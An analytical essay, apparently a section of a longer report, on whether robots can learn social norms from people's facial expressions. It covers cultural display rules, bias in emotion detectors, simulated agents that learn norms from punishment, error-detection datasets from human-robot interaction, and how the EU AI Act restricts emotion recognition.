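The two sides disagree about what the same data show. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between emotions and their full predicted expressions, or 0.23 counting partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and of the expression averaged 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) concludes the opposite,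 noting that the association is larger than 76% of the average effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

They use "reliably" in different ways. A correlation of 0.30 is large for psychology and good evidence that faces and feelings are linked. But it accounts for only 9% of the variation, so a robot that inferred one person's feelings from one face would often be wrong.

### When people hide what they feel

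Universalists can explain many missing scowls by display rules, which people learn while growing up and which govern when, how and to whom they should show emotion. Paul Ekman Group's *Universal facial expressions* credits Ekman with the term. Display rules are themselves norms, so a robot that looks for reactions to broken norms also has to account for the norms about showing those reactions.

*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of the faces people make. In a classic experiment, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings by smiling, while the Americans kept the same expressions as before. A common explanation is that people in collectivist societies think showing negative emotions harms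 social harmony (Yan, Young and Andrews, 2017).

People may take a moment to start masking their emotions. In another study in the review, 84 athletes at the 2004 Olympics first reacted to winning or losing in similar ways across cultures, but within a few seconds those from collectivist cultures masked their emotions more. A robot might therefore learn most from the first second or two of a reaction, if it could detect when the reaction began. But people took almost 19 seconds on average to react to the coffee robot's errors, and their first reaction to a robot in their way is probably weaker than an athlete's to losing an Olympic match.

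Gallant and colleagues conclude that spontaneous expressions are largely universal and that culture mainly affects posed ones. But their table lists cultural differences in 8 of the 14 studies that recorded only spontaneous expressions, as well as in all four studies of posed ones. Many of the differences in spontaneous expressions were in how strongly or how often people made them. These differences may be compatible with the universalist theory, but they matter for a detector, which misses weak expressions. In a study of 740,984 people watching advertisements in 12 countries, for example, people in individualist countries furrowed their brows more. A robot that used the same threshold everywhere would find more disapproval in those countries, even if people elsewhere disliked the advertisements just as much.

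*Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that also fits poorly with the review's conclusion. White American and Asian American observers were better at recognising emotions in their own group when the expressions were spontaneous, but not when they were posed. The spontaneous set contained only 14 expressions, so this is weak evidence.

Display rules can't explain every case where an angry person doesn't scowl, because babies don't follow them. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which researchers held one-year-olds' arms to make them angry. The babies made the predicted angry face 24% of the time, and more than half made the face predicted for surprise. The babies were too young to tell the researchers whether they were angry.

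Recent universalist research allows for more cultural variation than the early photograph studies did. *The expression of awe* (2026) reports that people from five cultures shared 63% of the elements of an expression of awe when they imagined coming upon a huge waterfall. Most researchers on both sides now accept that expressions have a shared core and vary around it. The main question for a robot is how much it can infer from a face alone.

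### A polite smile and averted eyes

Suppose a delivery robot rolls between an employee and her manager while they are talking. The employee smiles slightly and looks away. There are at least four explanations:

| Why she smiles and looks away | What the robot should learn | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| People in this office show annoyance that way | Don't pass between people | Colleagues recognise the look as annoyance |
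| She is annoyed but hides it from her manager | Don't pass between people | She reacts differently when the manager is absent |
| Nobody in the office minds | Passing is acceptable | She and her colleagues say so in private |
| She rarely makes eye contact | Nothing from her gaze | She looks away as often when the robot isn't there |

The top row covers how people express disapproval, the second when it is polite to show it, and the third what they disapprove of. Ekman and colleagues made these distinctions in 1969, writing that cultures may differ in what evokes an emotion and in the rules for controlling its display, even if they share the same facial movements.

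Differences in what people disapprove of are easy to overlook because they don't show in the face. For example, Barrett and colleagues note that Samoans briefly raise their eyebrows as a general sign for "yes", while in Japan the same gesture is an impolite way for adults to greet each other. A robot with movable eyebrows could offend people in one place with a gesture that is welcome in another, and even a perfect emotion detector would not help it predict the offence.

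A robot that has learned from people who frown openly will probably take the employee's smile as approval. Suppose that where the robot was trained, people smile and look away 5% of the time when they mind its behaviour and 20% of the time when they don't. If the robot starts with a 50% probability that the employee minds, this reaction lowers it to 20%. But if the figures in her office, where people often mask annoyance, are 30% and 20%, the same reaction should raise the probability to 60%.

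Repeated reactions make the mistake much worse. After five such reactions from people who react independently, the robot would put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 that passing is acceptable, whereas the right figures for the office would give odds of more than 7 to 1 that it is not.

A designer might also make the opposite mistake and program the robot to assume that people in a certain country hide their annoyance behind smiles. The robot would then treat a friendly employee as offended and stop doing something she liked. Gallant and colleagues criticise studies that use nationality as a substitute for culture, and one study in their review found differences even between children in Paris and children on the French Riviera.

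Smiling depends on social interaction as well as culture. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of 55 winning judo fighters in which only 8 produced the kind of smile that people often take as a sign of genuine happiness, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time. If the employee smiles at her manager, she may not be reacting to the robot.

### People who differ from those around them

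Even people who grew up in the same place react differently. *From seeing to showing* (2026) describes an experiment by Carney Landis, who used music, smells and electric shocks to provoke emotions and found that spontaneous expressions varied substantially from person to person. A robot that relies on the local average can therefore still misread an individual.

Averted eyes are an especially unreliable sign of disapproval in autistic people. Many of them make less eye contact than others expect, often because they find it uncomfortable or distracting, or because they listen better when they look elsewhere. If someone looks away in 70% of conversations whether or not anything is wrong, an averted gaze has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the robot's estimate of whether they disapprove. A robot that treated it as disapproval would keep collecting false evidence, and might learn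 to keep its distance from someone who may have been happy to have it nearby.

The reverse error is also likely. Some autistic people show little facial expression when they are upset, or express their distress in ways that non-autistic observers misread. If non-autistic observers label the training data, the detector will learn their misreadings, and testing it against the same observers' labels will not reveal the errors.

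### Unequal errors

Differences between groups can come from the people, the software or the labels. *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor* (2026) cites earlier research in East Asia in which FaceReader, a commercial program, could recognise happiness and surprise but had more difficulty with anger, disgust, fear and sadness. This is a problem for a robot that needs to notice disapproval, because it would miss a person's annoyance even though it could detect a polite smile.

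The software may not be the only problem. Gallant and colleagues describe a study in which 65 Japanese adults made faces for FaceReader. The participants could make the faces that the program's categories assume, and their expressions were clearer when they copied a photograph than when they responded to a scenario. But the faces they chose for the scenarios did not match the predicted expressions.

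Race can also affect the output. Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan told Scientific American that some algorithms associate Black faces with negative emotions no matter how much the person smiles. Cowen and Prasad tested their own network on an existing set of labelled images and report consistent performance across the demographic groups in it. But if the labellers saw more anger in some groups' faces, a network could reproduce their labels equally well for every group and still be unfair.

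Small differences in a detector's accuracy between groups matter once a robot learns from its reports. In the original corridor example, 17% of the detector's reports were right, and it gave false alarms in 5% of harmless moments. If the false-alarm rate is 10% for another group, only about 9% of the reports about that group are right. Over 1,000 harmless encounters with each group, the robot would wrongly record about 50 disapproving reactions from the first group and 100 from the second. It could conclude that the second group dislikes robots and start avoiding them.

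Vision-language models need the same checks. Hong and colleagues found that Gemini's descriptions were more positive than those of human observers, but their 36 videos are too few to tell reliably whether this bias is larger for some groups. A model with this bias would be especially likely to mistake a masking smile for a happy one.

### What designers can do

The most direct remedy for individual differences is personal calibration, in which the robot learns how someone usually looks and then watches for changes. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* gives this some support, arguing that Durán and Fernández-Dols would have found an even stronger link between faces and emotions if their main analyses had included studies that compare people with themselves. Detectors in robot studies have also generally done much better on people they were trained on, although overlapping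 video frames inflated several of those scores.

Calibration would stop the robot from misinterpreting someone who always looks away, but it would not help with someone who always hides annoyance, because the robot would treat the expression that hides it as that person's normal one.

Designers can also train a detector on local people. Barrett and colleagues report how well programs recognise facial action units, judged against trained human coders. With pictures taken in ideal conditions, the best programs were about 99% accurate when the training and test images came from the same database, and about 90% when they came from different ones. In a 2017 competition with everyday images, accuracy fell below 83% and F1 below 0.65, even though the programs had a million training images. Programs have improved since, but the pattern suggests that designers should collect data from local people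 in the place where the robot will work, using the robot's own camera.

Labels from local people are as important as images of local faces. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries copy expressions from photographs and rate what each one conveyed in their own languages. A neural network then learned to predict the meanings that people in each country gave to the facial movements, ignoring other features of the faces. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026) describes separate models of more than 60 emotional expressions for Western European and East Asian participants. Both methods could correct a detector that interprets every face by one country's conventions. But they measure what people think an expression conveys, so a robot couldn't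 use either to detect that someone was smiling to hide annoyance. For that, designers would need people's private reports of what they thought of the robot.

Context helped to classify Vizzy's errors, and it could help a robot recognise masked reactions because display rules depend on who is present, but no test described here has shown that it does. A model can also learn the wrong context. If its training data came from places where people enjoy practical jokes, it may predict amusement in an office where such jokes are unwelcome.

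The delivery robot could at least compare the employee's reactions with her manager present and absent. If she smiles and looks away both times, the robot has learned little. If she smiles and steps aside when her manager is there but frowns at the same manoeuvre when she is with a colleague, she was probably smiling to be polite.

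## Discomfort where no norm was broken

Even if the delivery robot correctly detects the employee's annoyance, that doesn't show whether the robot did anything wrong. People dislike many things that are proper, such as getting a parking fine or being asked whether they have taken their tablets. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* contrasts "I do not like your behavior", which reports a feeling, with "Your behavior is inappropriate", which makes a claim about what is permissible. Frowns give a robot evidence of the feeling, from which it has to infer whether its behavior was permissible.

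In 2018 the roboticists Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil proposed building robot ethics on this kind of inference. They argued that a robot should aim for behaviour that people find socially acceptable and learn what that is from social feedback, much as children do. The University of Oxford's *From social interaction to ethical AI*, an outline of a talk on the same argument, objects that much of the debate about machine ethics concerns dilemmas on which people can't agree. Engineers can't build a robot that gives the right answer if nobody knows what it is. But people agree about much everyday conduct, and a robot on a ward will have to decide when to interrupt someone far more often than it will have to choose whom to sacrifice.

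The proposal also addresses a practical problem. A designer can check a conventional machine before selling it, but a robot that learns from people keeps changing, so one that passed every test at the factory may behave differently after a year on a hospital ward. Somebody has to keep checking it. The people around it are well placed to do so because they see what it does and know the local rules, and children learn manners from such people long before they can defend a moral theory.

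Feedback from people also has an advantage over text as a source of norms, because people who frown at a robot are reacting by current standards. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that texts such as children's stories may include outdated norms, and that a robot trained on them could help those norms persist.

This is a strong argument for letting robots learn manners from the people around them. It can serve as a basis for ethics only if people's disapproval reveals the group's norms and a robot ought to follow them.

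### Agents that learn from punishment

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, give a precise account of how disapproval can become a rule. Their agents live in simulated worlds and can punish each other with a short-range beam, or zap. The method works like this:

1. Whenever one agent is in range to zap another, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. A zap counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.
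2. Every agent receives all of these records and uses them to train its own classifier, which predicts from a picture of the scene whether the group would punish.
3. An agent that zaps another gets a bonus if its classifier's output is at least 0.5, and a penalty if it is lower. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus.

Agents thus earn the bonus for punishing as the group does, not for obeying. They learn to obey to avoid being zapped. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps. If a second follows soon afterwards, the agent loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps.

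The researchers trained the classifier to minimise this loss:

loss = −(average of log p over punished cases) − (average of log(1 − p) over unpunished cases)

Here p is the classifier's output. The formula averages the two kinds of case separately, so punishments count as much in total as the far more common cases in which nobody fired. In an invented example, agents have 1,000 chances to zap someone, and an ideal classifier learns from the results.

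| Colour of the other agent | Chances to zap | Zaps | Share zapped | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 200 | 20 | 10% | 0.73 |
| Red | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 0.38 |

The classifier recommends zapping grey agents, although the group left them unpunished nine times out of ten. It has learned what the group punishes more often than other things, even when that punishment is rare. This is useful if people seldom show disapproval, but a small minority's reactions can also become a rule.

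In one of the two games, 16 agents planted and ate berries of three colours. The more a colour dominated, the faster it grew, so the group did best by planting only one colour. But half the agents liked red berries best and half liked green, and all preferred eating to planting. Agents took on the colour of the berry they had last planted and could turn grey when they ate, which made freeloaders easy to spot. In the other game, agents had to concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution before apples would grow.

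Even after losing reward to punishments, agents with the classifier earned more in both games than agents without it. In 20 runs of the berry game, the dominant colour covered more than half of the field on average. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the agents did better because of whom they zapped.

However, a group can enforce a rule that none of its members would have chosen. Some groups settled on blue berries, which were nobody's favourite. If agents happened to plant blue early on and zapped those who didn't plant, the classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved. Agents earned a bonus for punishing in line with the classifiers, which kept the pattern going.

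Vinitsky and colleagues define a transgression as whatever the group has punished, so every transgression in their ground truth is a broken norm by definition. Their agents also know exactly which events count as punishment. Real disapproval is less clear, especially when it is a frown. The researchers compare the agents' punishing zaps to car horns, which drivers use both to scold each other and to warn of danger. Even the agents sometimes had a selfish reason to zap, since it kept rivals away from the berries.

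The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the cleaning game, earnings rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment had eliminated an act, the classifiers received no new examples of it and stopped classifying it as disapproved. A robot that had stopped driving between people would likewise get no more frowns for it. But a robot with a frozen classifier can't keep up with changing norms, so it loses one of the main advantages of learning from live feedback.

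### A taboo on a harmless berry

An earlier simulation by some of the same researchers shows that punishment reveals little about a rule's purpose. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents earned 4 points for each berry they ate, but one of the 24 kinds was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then it had eaten many other berries and could not easily tell which kind was poisonous.

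Some groups had a taboo on the poisonous berry. The program marked any agent that ate the berry by making it appear a different colour to the others. An agent that zapped a marked agent gained 15 points overall and its target lost 35, but an agent that zapped an unmarked one lost 20. The taboo helped because agents could learn to avoid the berry without discovering that it was poisonous.

Other groups had a second taboo, on a harmless berry. In the middle stages of training, these groups learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably than groups with only the useful taboo, and they achieved better outcomes. Köster and colleagues suggest that the pointless rule gave agents more practice at punishing.

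The program specified whom the agents should punish and rewarded them for doing it, so they might have learned to enforce a ban on any berry. They did not invent either taboo or judge whether it was sensible. The two taboos looked the same to an agent that had not learned what the poison did. A robot that watched the punishments could learn that the group banned both berries, but not that only one of the bans protected anyone.

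This gives a robot some reason to respect rules that look pointless. Köster and colleagues describe Latin American groups that add ash when cooking maize but generally can't explain the custom except as tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. A robot cook that left out the ash because nobody could justify it might do serious harm. But the same deference would preserve harmful customs, and Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that social norms can discriminate unfairly.

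Groups also have rules about punishment. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls these metanorms and notes that they vary substantially between societies. Where people think it rude to scold a stranger, a robot that took the lack of scolding as permission would learn that almost everything was allowed.

### Awkwardness and mistakes with a coaching robot

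Researchers can measure how often discomfort and mistakes coincide using data from the 2024 ERR@HRI challenge. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) describes recordings of a robot that led employees through positive-psychology exercises at work over four weeks. Twenty-three people agreed to share processed data from a total of 89 sessions.

Two annotators marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting, not responding or giving a reply that didn't fit. Separately, they marked when the person seemed awkward, meaning confused, uncertain, distressed or uncomfortable. Not all of the mistakes are broken norms, since a slow internet connection can also delay a robot's response, but most people would object to a human coach who did the same things. The table divides the recordings using the totals Spitale and colleagues report.

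| | Robot making a mistake | No mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Person awkward | 39 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Person not awkward | 73 minutes | 499 minutes |

People seemed awkward for about 35% of the time that the robot was making a mistake, and about 33% of all the awkward time fell during mistakes. If the two had been unrelated, they would have overlapped for about 19 minutes instead of 39. Awkwardness was about 2.6 times as common during mistakes as at other times. In the invented corridor example, seeing awkwardness would raise the probability of a violation from 2% to only 5% at that ratio, even if the robot detected awkwardness perfectly.

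Mistakes and awkwardness may be more closely connected than they appear, because people can keep looking awkward after a mistake ends. *Predicting Errors and Failures in Human-Robot Interaction from Multi-Modal Temporal Data* (Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster, 2024) reports that mistakes lasted 9.5 seconds on average and awkwardness 15 seconds. But annotators who had just seen a mistake may have been quicker to see awkwardness in the person's face. The instructions to competitors also described awkwardness as discomfort "without any robot mistakes", which seems inconsistent with the 39 minutes that contain both.

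Some people may have felt awkward simply because they were discussing their feelings with a machine at work. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, argues that people tend to like familiar behaviour and feel uneasy about unfamiliar behaviour. Since approved behaviour is also more common, unease is a reasonable guide to what a group disapproves of among its own members. It is a poorer guide to what they disapprove of in a new robot, because almost everything the robot does is unfamiliar.

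Detectors had difficulty with both labels. The table compares the organisers' baseline and models from two of the competing teams with a program that never reports a problem. It shows accuracy followed by F1, averaged over moments with and without a problem, for five people not in the training data. For Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster, it uses the model they marked as their best on each task.

| | Never reports a problem | Organisers' baseline | Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster | Pramanick and Rossi |
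|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's mistakes | 83%, 0.45 | 71%, 0.54 | 80%, 0.52 | 82%, 0.46 |
| Awkwardness | 77%, 0.43 | 73%, 0.57 | 77%, 0.50 | 76%, 0.45 |
| Either | 66%, 0.40 | 68%, 0.42 | 69%, 0.54 | 68%, 0.42 |

Some of the most accurate models had learned to flag almost nothing. Pramanick and Rossi (2024) report in *PRISCA at ERR@HRI 2024* that their third-place model caught 18% of the awkward moments and 2% of the mistakes in their development data.

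The winning entry, *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*, relied heavily on information about who spoke when, and adding posture data worsened its performance. A long silence after someone has asked a question is good evidence that the robot failed to answer, whatever the person's face shows. As with Vizzy, the robot's own behaviour partly indicated whether something had gone wrong.

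*VITA* (2023) describes a coaching robot that checked for mistakes and awkwardness as it worked and found none. But some users said it had interrupted them or kept them waiting too long. The researchers looked at five randomly chosen clips and found such problems, though milder than in an earlier study. A robot that learned from this detector would have had no evidence of them.

*Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* reports a much better average accuracy, 93.5%, for the best model trained on one person at a time. But even perfect detection of awkwardness would not change how often people in the coaching sessions felt awkward when the robot made no mistake.

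### The same errors from a livelier robot

How people react to a robot's error may also depend on the robot's manner. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), people talked face to face with a humanoid robot that was either animated or still. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the participants were 50 men, and a hidden operator controlled the robot, Pepper. It made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half of the men, and said the same things to the others without moving.

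After two sessions without errors, the robot began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks, defend its choices with illogical reasons and ask the men to repeat themselves. The researchers surveyed the men about their trust and measured how often they changed a decision to match the robot's advice. The researchers also measured the hormone oxytocin in the men's saliva and used near-infrared light to monitor activity at the front of the brain.

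Trust in both versions of the robot fell sharply, and the robot lost more than half its influence over the men's choices. Errors also came with more activity in brain areas that people use to reason about other minds, but only with the expressive robot. The researchers conclude that the men treated the expressive robot's errors more like violations by a person, and the motionless robot's more like glitches.

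The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. The researchers designed all of the errors as violations of cooperative norms, so the study does not show that people mistake a genuine malfunction for rudeness. The conclusion also depends on interpreting brain activity, and the same areas may be more active for other reasons, such as following a confusing argument. But confusion alone would not explain the difference between the two versions, since the same things were said in both. The errors came in the last session, when the men may have been tired, but a check that varied the order weakly supported the same pattern.

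Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, describe people becoming more suspicious of a humanoid that makes errors, especially an expressive one. Someone can doubt a partner's competence without thinking it has behaved improperly. If the researchers are right, a robot also can't assume that a stronger reaction means a more serious breach. The same interruption might draw a glare if the robot is expressive but only a shrug if it is motionless.

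### When disapproval teaches the wrong rule

Suppose a man has agreed that a robot should remind him to take his heart tablets at eight each evening. The reminder comes during his favourite programme, and he scowls and snaps at the robot. If the robot learns as Nico did, starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and counting a scolding as −1, the value of reminding him falls to −0.5. Staying silent still has a value of 0, so the robot stops reminding him. It then gets no further evidence about reminders, and the man will probably look content even though he is missing his tablets.

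The robot has learned to avoid annoying him, even though this endangers his health. His face shows his annoyance immediately, while the harm from a missed dose may take weeks to appear. The poisonous berry posed the same problem, and the taboo helped because it gave the agents information they could not easily get from their own experience. Here the man's earlier agreement provides that information. His scowl may still be useful to the robot, since he might reasonably object to being talked to over the television. The robot could keep the reminder but give it at a quieter moment.

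Prejudice is a harder problem. Suppose a robot serves coffee in a café where one customer in ten resents seeing members of a minority served and frowns whenever the robot serves one. Every customer also has a 5% chance of frowning for unrelated reasons, whoever is being served. The robot serves 1,000 people from the minority and 1,000 others, each with one onlooker. It sees about 145 frowns when it serves the minority and 50 when it serves the others.

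A classifier trained like those of Vinitsky and colleagues would score serving a minority customer at 0.61 and serving anyone else at 0.33. It would therefore classify serving minority customers as disapproved, although about 85% of onlookers showed no objection. The detector has made no mistakes in this example, so better face reading would not help, and more data would only make the robot more confident in that classification.

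If most of the café's customers shared the prejudice, their expectation would fit the definition of a norm, because a group would hold it and back it with disapproval. The robot would be wrong to follow this norm even if it had learned it correctly. A defender of social acceptability could reply that the wider society rejects such discrimination. This is a good reply, but the robot can't observe the wider society's disapproval in the café. Its designers would have to give it that standard in advance, so its ethics could no longer come only from the reactions around it.

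A robot can also break a norm without anyone present minding. Suppose it waits for its next delivery on the wheelchair ramp outside an office. For 200 mornings, everyone who passes can use the steps and ignores the robot. Under the simulated agents' scheme, it would record 200 approvals. But wheelchair users may have found the ramp blocked and switched to another entrance, in which case the robot has driven away the people who would have objected. Some passers-by may also mind but hide it, as three participants did with Robovie II.

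### Checking what a reaction means

Designers could have a robot compare several people's reactions before drawing a conclusion, and some evidence supports this. In the cleaning game, simulated agents that learned from everyone's observations of punishment did better than those that learned only from their own, who in turn did better than agents without a classifier. Pooling viewers' reactions also helped the EMPATHIC network rank a robot arm's performances. In the café, the robot could ignore an objection unless most onlookers seemed to share it.

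But such a strict test would miss many real norms, because people often don't react visibly. It also would not help where most onlookers were prejudiced.

The robot could instead compare reactions to the same act when different people are at the counter. If onlookers frown more only when it serves coffee to members of a minority, they probably object to the customers and not to the service. However, the robot would see a similar pattern if it served people who had jumped the queue, and then the onlookers would be frowning at a real breach of a norm. It can't tell the two cases apart unless it already knows that jumping the queue is a legitimate reason to refuse service and belonging to a minority is not.

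Another approach is to model the cause of the emotion. The tea ceremony studies suggest that people do this when they infer a broken rule from an angry face. A robot would also have to allow for emotions that have nothing to do with it. In *Is It Me or the Robot?*, some people showed signs of annoyance during a task with no robot present, which is another reason to calibrate the robot to each person. Unrelated emotions can affect even deliberate punishment. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites research in which people made angry by an unrelated video punished more than people made happy by one.

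Modelling causes could help with the man watching television if the robot recognised that he was annoyed by the interruption rather than the reminder itself. It would help less in the café, where the prejudiced customer's frown does express disapproval of what the robot did. Even a perfect explanation of the frown would not show whether that disapproval was justified.

The most cautious option is for a robot to treat a reaction only as a reason to ask. Stiber and colleagues' robot arm did this when it detected a possible error, and participants seemed to like its questions. *Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You* (2024) begins to examine how a coaching robot should repair its mistakes, which could help once a person has confirmed a mistake. Explanations help people too. *Punish and Voice* compared punishment alone, messages alone and the two together, and punishment did more for cooperation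 when people also stated the norm.

The wording of the question matters. The man will probably say yes if the robot asks whether the reminder bothered him, but if it asks whether it should stop reminding him, he may say no and suggest half past eight. However, a robot that asks too often will itself become annoying, and on the ramp, the people who would need it clear are not there to ask.

In the café, the prejudiced customer might answer frankly that people like that should wait until everyone else has had their coffee. The robot would then have a clear statement of the rule without having to interpret anyone's face, but it should still refuse to follow it.

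## Privacy and the law on machines that read emotion

The café robot has to film every customer to notice one frown. It can't turn on its camera only when it breaks a norm, because it hasn't yet learned what the norms are. In the invented corridor, 98% of the moments a robot recorded would contain no violation. The robot would also have to keep its video for a while, because people can be slow to react, as the café robot's customers were.

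Some remedies for misread faces need even more data. To calibrate itself to someone, a robot has to recognise that person and store how they usually look. To tell whether the employee in the corridor was smiling out of politeness, it would compare her expressions with and without her manager present. It would then hold a record of how she behaves around her manager, which might interest her employer.

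The same recordings can support inferences unrelated to robots. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a program that looks for early signs of disease in the way patients walk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the example of software that analyzes employees' faces in meetings to detect whether they intend to resign. Such guesses may be wrong, and people who don't know about the recording can't correct them.

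Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 American workers about software that reads employees' emotions. The workers saw it as a deep violation of privacy, and the researchers concluded that employees might manage their expressions to keep their feelings private. People may mind less being read by a delivery robot they pass once, because its owner has no power over them, whereas a robot that watches nurses usually belongs to their employer.

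### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, biometric data includes faces, voices, gait, eye movements and EEG. The definition therefore covers all the main types of signals researchers have tried to use. It does not cover a program that infers someone's mood from a typed complaint, because typed words are not biometric data.

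According to *Recital 18*, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, a system that detects an obvious expression or gesture is recognising emotion only if someone uses it to identify or infer one. The European Commission gives the examples of a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile, which is allowed, and a system that infers from a frown that an employee is angry with customers, which is emotion recognition.

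Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur lists this use in *Prohibited practices*. Lawmakers' main reasons were that workers and students are in a weak position to object, and that the science is doubtful because expressions vary so much between cultures, situations and individuals.

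In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the exceptions to the ban narrowly. The medical exception covers certified medical devices and helping an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions, but not checking staff for burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so judges could read the ban differently.

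Emotion recognition outside the ban is generally "high-risk", so its makers will have to meet requirements such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and the new deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027.

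The duty to tell people about emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, and the amendment did not postpone it. Until December 2027, a shop can use an emotion-reading robot on its customers without meeting the high-risk requirements, but it has to tell them about it and obey other laws.

Under the European Commission (2026) guidelines of 20 July, whoever deploys a system that reads emotion must inform everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure. The information must be clear and accessible to people with disabilities. The duty still applies if the system analyses a recording later.

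### Does turning a face into a reward count?

EMPATHIC's network maps a face directly to a reward without labeling an emotion. A manufacturer could argue that such a network only learns which visible expressions tend to accompany which outcomes, and so infers nothing about feelings.

The European Commission's examples suggest that a robot that learns from frowns would count as emotion recognition, though none matches this case exactly. They include a call-centre program that gauges customers' satisfaction from their voices, and a system that tracks players' faces and gaze to find the parts of a video game that need improving. Like the robot, the video game system uses people's reactions to improve a product rather than to judge them. But it does so by identifying excitement, anger and frustration, so the manufacturer could still argue that EMPATHIC's network is different.

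The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the law is also unclear about systems that infer emotion only as a secondary function. A robot maker might say that its robot is meant to learn good behaviour and that any emotion the network infers is incidental.

The case for counting it as emotion recognition seems stronger. A viewer's face helps to predict the taxi's reward because it shows how the viewer feels about what happened. The researchers also used the network's output to score how positive people looked when a robot arm sorted rubbish. The European Commission warns companies not to avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", and calling it "disapproval" would do much the same.

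The European Commission allows schools to use software that tracks students' eyes during online exams, as long as it does not infer feelings such as anxiety. The same reasoning should allow a robot to locate a mechanical problem by noticing that someone is staring at its elbow, as long as it does not infer what that person feels.

A system that only correlates social cues with failures, as Bremers and colleagues advised, is easier to defend legally. But the closer a robot comes to working out a norm from someone's anger, as people did with the tea ceremony, the more clearly it is inferring emotions.

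The definition covers systems that infer intentions as well as emotions. Read literally, it could include navigation systems that use gait and gaze to predict where a pedestrian is about to go, although they infer nothing about feelings. The ban mentions only emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions too, and the Commission has not explained how to tell the two apart.

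### Three robots

The table shows how the rules apply to a factory arm, a hospital delivery robot and a home robot, assuming that each one infers emotions and that no medical or safety exception applies.

| Person whose face the robot reads | Ban, since 2 February 2025 | Duty to inform, since 2 August 2026 | High-risk requirements, from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory co-worker | Applies | Irrelevant, since the use is illegal | Irrelevant, since the use is illegal |
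| Nurse | Applies | Irrelevant, since the use is illegal | Irrelevant, since the use is illegal |
| Patient or hospital visitor | Does not apply | Applies to the hospital | Apply |
| Guest in a private home | Does not apply | Probably does not bind the owner | Apply to the maker |
| Carer working in that home | Unclear | Unclear | Apply to the maker |

The factory arm, which learns from workers' frowns, is the clearest case of a banned use. The ban has no exception for good intentions or for workers who consent, so it applies even if the owner uses the frowns only to make the arm work better with people and never to report on them. The European Commission treats software that monitors the emotional tone of video meetings as illegal even when the aim is to prevent conflict. It does allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results can't affect their job. The owner of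 a robot that deleted its data immediately might ask for similar treatment, but here the robot is being trained, not the worker.

The safety exception could apply if the arm is dangerous. The European Commission accepts that an employer may measure stress or lack of concentration where either would create a specific danger, such as near dangerous machines. But the employer has to consider whether something less intrusive would work, and a barrier or a stop button often would. The employer also can't use the data for any other purpose. If the arm stopped because a co-worker looked alarmed, the employer could not keep the recording to teach the arm where people like their tools placed.

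The Digital Omnibus also moved the EU's regulation of machinery towards what *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes as a "sectoral approach", which relies more on the EU's machinery law. This probably doesn't make it legal for the arm to use frowns, because the ban concerns what an employer does with a system rather than the kind of product that contains it.

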